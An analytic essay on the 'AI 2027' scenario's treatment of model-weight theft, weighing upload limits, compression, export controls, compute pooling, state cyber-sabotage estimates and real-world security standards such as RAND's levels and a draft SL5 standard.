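The AI Futures Project explains in its notes that OpenBrain's simplest reliable defence would be to close every fast connection out of its datacentres. But datacentres that train a model together must exchange weights quickly, so closing every connection would slow research too much. OpenBrain instead closes most of its external connections and monitors and encrypts the rest.

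A few months later, these limits protect Agent-3, whose file is about ten terabytes. A theft like the one in February would now take more than three months. The AI Futures Project admits that China could still succeed with a billion-dollar operation, but in the story American intelligence agencies are confident they would at least know about it in advance.

The delay matters because the stolen model gets older while it is being copied. If copying Agent-3 took three months and installing it took another two weeks, the copy would be three and a half months old by the time it was ready, and no use to DeepCent, which is only two months behind. An upload limit can therefore make theft pointless even when it is still possible. The limit protects much less against a follower that is far behind. If DeepCent were six months behind, the same theft would still gain it two and a half months.

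The defence weakens as files get smaller:

| Size of the file | Time to copy it | Age once installed | Gain for a follower two months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes | 3 months | 3.5 months | None |
| 5 terabytes | 6 weeks | 2 months | None |
| 2.5 terabytes | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 to 4 weeks |

These simple calculations assume that the limit on data flow stays the same. A company can halve the file by storing each weight with half as many bits, though this usually lowers quality somewhat. Dean also expects better algorithms to shrink frontier models from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December. To keep the same protection, OpenBrain has to halve the data it could lose each month, from 5 terabytes to 2.5. The stolen Agent-2 file is smaller still, at about three terabytes, although Dean's table lists frontier models at eight terabytes two months before the theft.

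AI 2027 includes only one theft, but its authors nearly had China steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and one of them later called the choice a toss-up. They stopped at one theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft much harder and slower, at a fairly low cost. And China is only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so another copy would gain it too little to justify a much more expensive operation. The story also moves so fast that there is time for only a few operations that take a month or more. OpenBrain has just three main models to steal before its security becomes very good, so even two thefts would take most of them.

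Critics think China would probably have stolen a later model too. Since the scenario came out, developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and stronger compression now looks possible. Both changes make upload limits less effective. A thief that already has Agent-2 may also not need all of the newer model's weights. If most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, DeepCent could recover much of it by training its copy on the newer model's output, which takes far less space than the weights. If the improvement came from a larger pretrained model, DeepCent would still need the full weights. One critic replied that the output would be easier to protect than algorithmic secrets, so OpenBrain's defences in December should cover it. By then, however, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are already in use.

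Specialists had the same argument about real companies. RAND reports a "heated debate" over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

The critics are right that a second theft is more likely than the story suggests, especially because the story assumes that OpenBrain detects the first theft the same morning. The ten participants in the second workshop gave the government less than even odds of finding out within a month. If nobody had noticed, OpenBrain would have had no new reason to close its connections, and China could have taken Agent-3 the same way it took Agent-2.

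The authors are also right that a second copy would shorten the lag by only a few weeks. But when AI speeds up research fiftyfold, three weeks of research equal almost three years of work by human researchers. A second theft would therefore barely change how long OpenBrain could pause without losing its lead, but it would make DeepCent's AI considerably more capable.

### What the United States can do in return

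The United States can't take back a stolen file, but it can make the file less useful by keeping China short of chips. In the story, the United States tightens export controls again in August 2027. Anthropic also recommends tighter controls. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps its lead by restricting China's access to compute and disrupting distillation. In the other, the United States does neither and Chinese companies catch up.

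Export controls take effect slowly because they stop new chips but leave China with those it already has. Suppose that DeepCent is two months behind with half of OpenBrain's compute, *b* is 0.5, and OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. If DeepCent's compute grows equally fast, DeepCent will be 3.2 months behind after six months. If its supply of new chips stops completely, it will be 3.8 months behind, a difference of less than three weeks. After a year, the difference is more than two months (6.3 months behind instead of 4.1). Controls that begin only after a theft would therefore matter little in a race as short as the one in *AI 2027*, but much more in one that lasts several years.

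The United States can also give OpenBrain more chips. In the slowdown ending, pooling raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to about 50 percent. If both companies had AI of the same quality and *b* were 0.5, DeepCent, with 7.5 percent of the world's compute, would then do research at 39 percent of OpenBrain's speed, down from 61 percent.

Pooling compute speeds up OpenBrain at once but does not immediately increase the calendar lag, which depends on how fast OpenBrain was progressing when it was at DeepCent's current level. If OpenBrain pools compute while it is two months ahead, DeepCent still has to repeat two months of progress that OpenBrain made with its old supply of chips. The lag grows faster only after that. Until then, the benefit is the extra research OpenBrain can do, including on safety.

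Sabotage acts more directly, by slowing DeepCent's research with the chips it already has. The first cyberattacks after the theft do little damage because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI compute to the Tianwan site and cut it off from outside networks. Dean expects both sides to hide their attacks at first, since an undetected fault could disrupt research for weeks or months, and to care less about secrecy later. He estimates these effects:

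| Date | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% |

OpenBrain's datacentres are more spread out and harder to defend, but DeepCent's AI is much worse at hacking. By December, OpenBrain's lead in hacking outweighs even the strict isolation of China's main site.

DeepCent's multipliers of 10 in August and 200 in December appear to include this damage. Without it, they would be about 11 and 333. Dean gives an example in a footnote that supports this reading but doesn't fit his table. He writes that OpenBrain's August multiplier would have been 27.8 instead of 25 without Chinese sabotage. That is a slowdown of 10 percent, while the table gives 3 percent. Perhaps he used DeepCent's figure by mistake.

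Even a 40 percent slowdown delays DeepCent only briefly when multipliers rise this fast. OpenBrain's multiplier grows from 25 to 1,000 between August and December. At that rate, going from 200 to 333 takes about two and a half weeks. The corresponding delay in August is about one week. If these estimates are right, sabotage in December offsets only part of the four months or so that DeepCent gained by stealing Agent-2.

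The estimates for sabotage are among the least reliable in the forecast. The authors were very unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If attackers did, each country could slow the other's project much more, and stolen weights would be worth less because DeepCent could not use them reliably. Dean tentatively expects defenders to gain the advantage in 2028, when AI systems can find and repair most weaknesses. The United States would then have only a short time to use sabotage to make up for a theft.

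### Weight security in 2026

When Dean wrote, he put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 for weights, partly because around 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with its weights. He thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading company to reach level 3 in 2026, once its models began to speed up AI research enough to make a theft more worrying.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports a similarly poor assessment from a meeting of about 50 specialists in July 2025. Participants thought that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or startup than to that of an organisation guarding national secrets. They also worried that companies can take a long time to discover a breach, and sometimes learn of it only from outsiders, which is another reason to doubt that OpenBrain would detect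 a theft the same morning. A background paper for the meeting quotes the NSA's fear of a "swarm of nation-state espionage" against American AI companies.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worked with government specialists and security engineers from AI companies on *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what level 5 would require. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft is meant above all for a company close to fully automating its AI research, which is roughly OpenBrain's position when it loses Agent-2. OpenBrain would have needed this protection by February 2027.

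The draft's plan centres on an upload limit stricter than OpenBrain's. A company would keep the weights in a separate part of a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how much data could leave that part, so the limit would hold even if other defences failed. Each such part would have to be inside a single building, and staff would carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices.

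Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make it impossible to train one model across several distant datacentres. An American company that followed the draft might therefore have to choose between protecting its weights and using all its chips for one training run.

Thiergart and colleagues list other obstacles that a company can't quickly remove after a theft. Current AI chips lack some of the protections they want, and chipmakers need years to add them. Companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough without the government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting methods would disrupt daily work even more, because at the top two levels it could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

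Public incidents reveal little about how well companies protect their weights from states. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September 2026 show strong demand for American models, but the companies the agencies named had collected the models' answers, not their weights.

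Thefts by states may also stay secret for a long time. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. So a company may have lost its weights without knowing it, and a government that knows of a theft may have reasons not to announce it.

The draft's six-month target does not contradict the 15 workshop participants who doubted that six months would be enough, because they were considering a government that starts late and spends heavily. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to begin years earlier on the slow work, including secure buildings and chips with the right protections, so that only the last steps remain when they decide to move to level 5. A company that waits for a theft before starting would probably need longer, and could lose its next model in the meantime.
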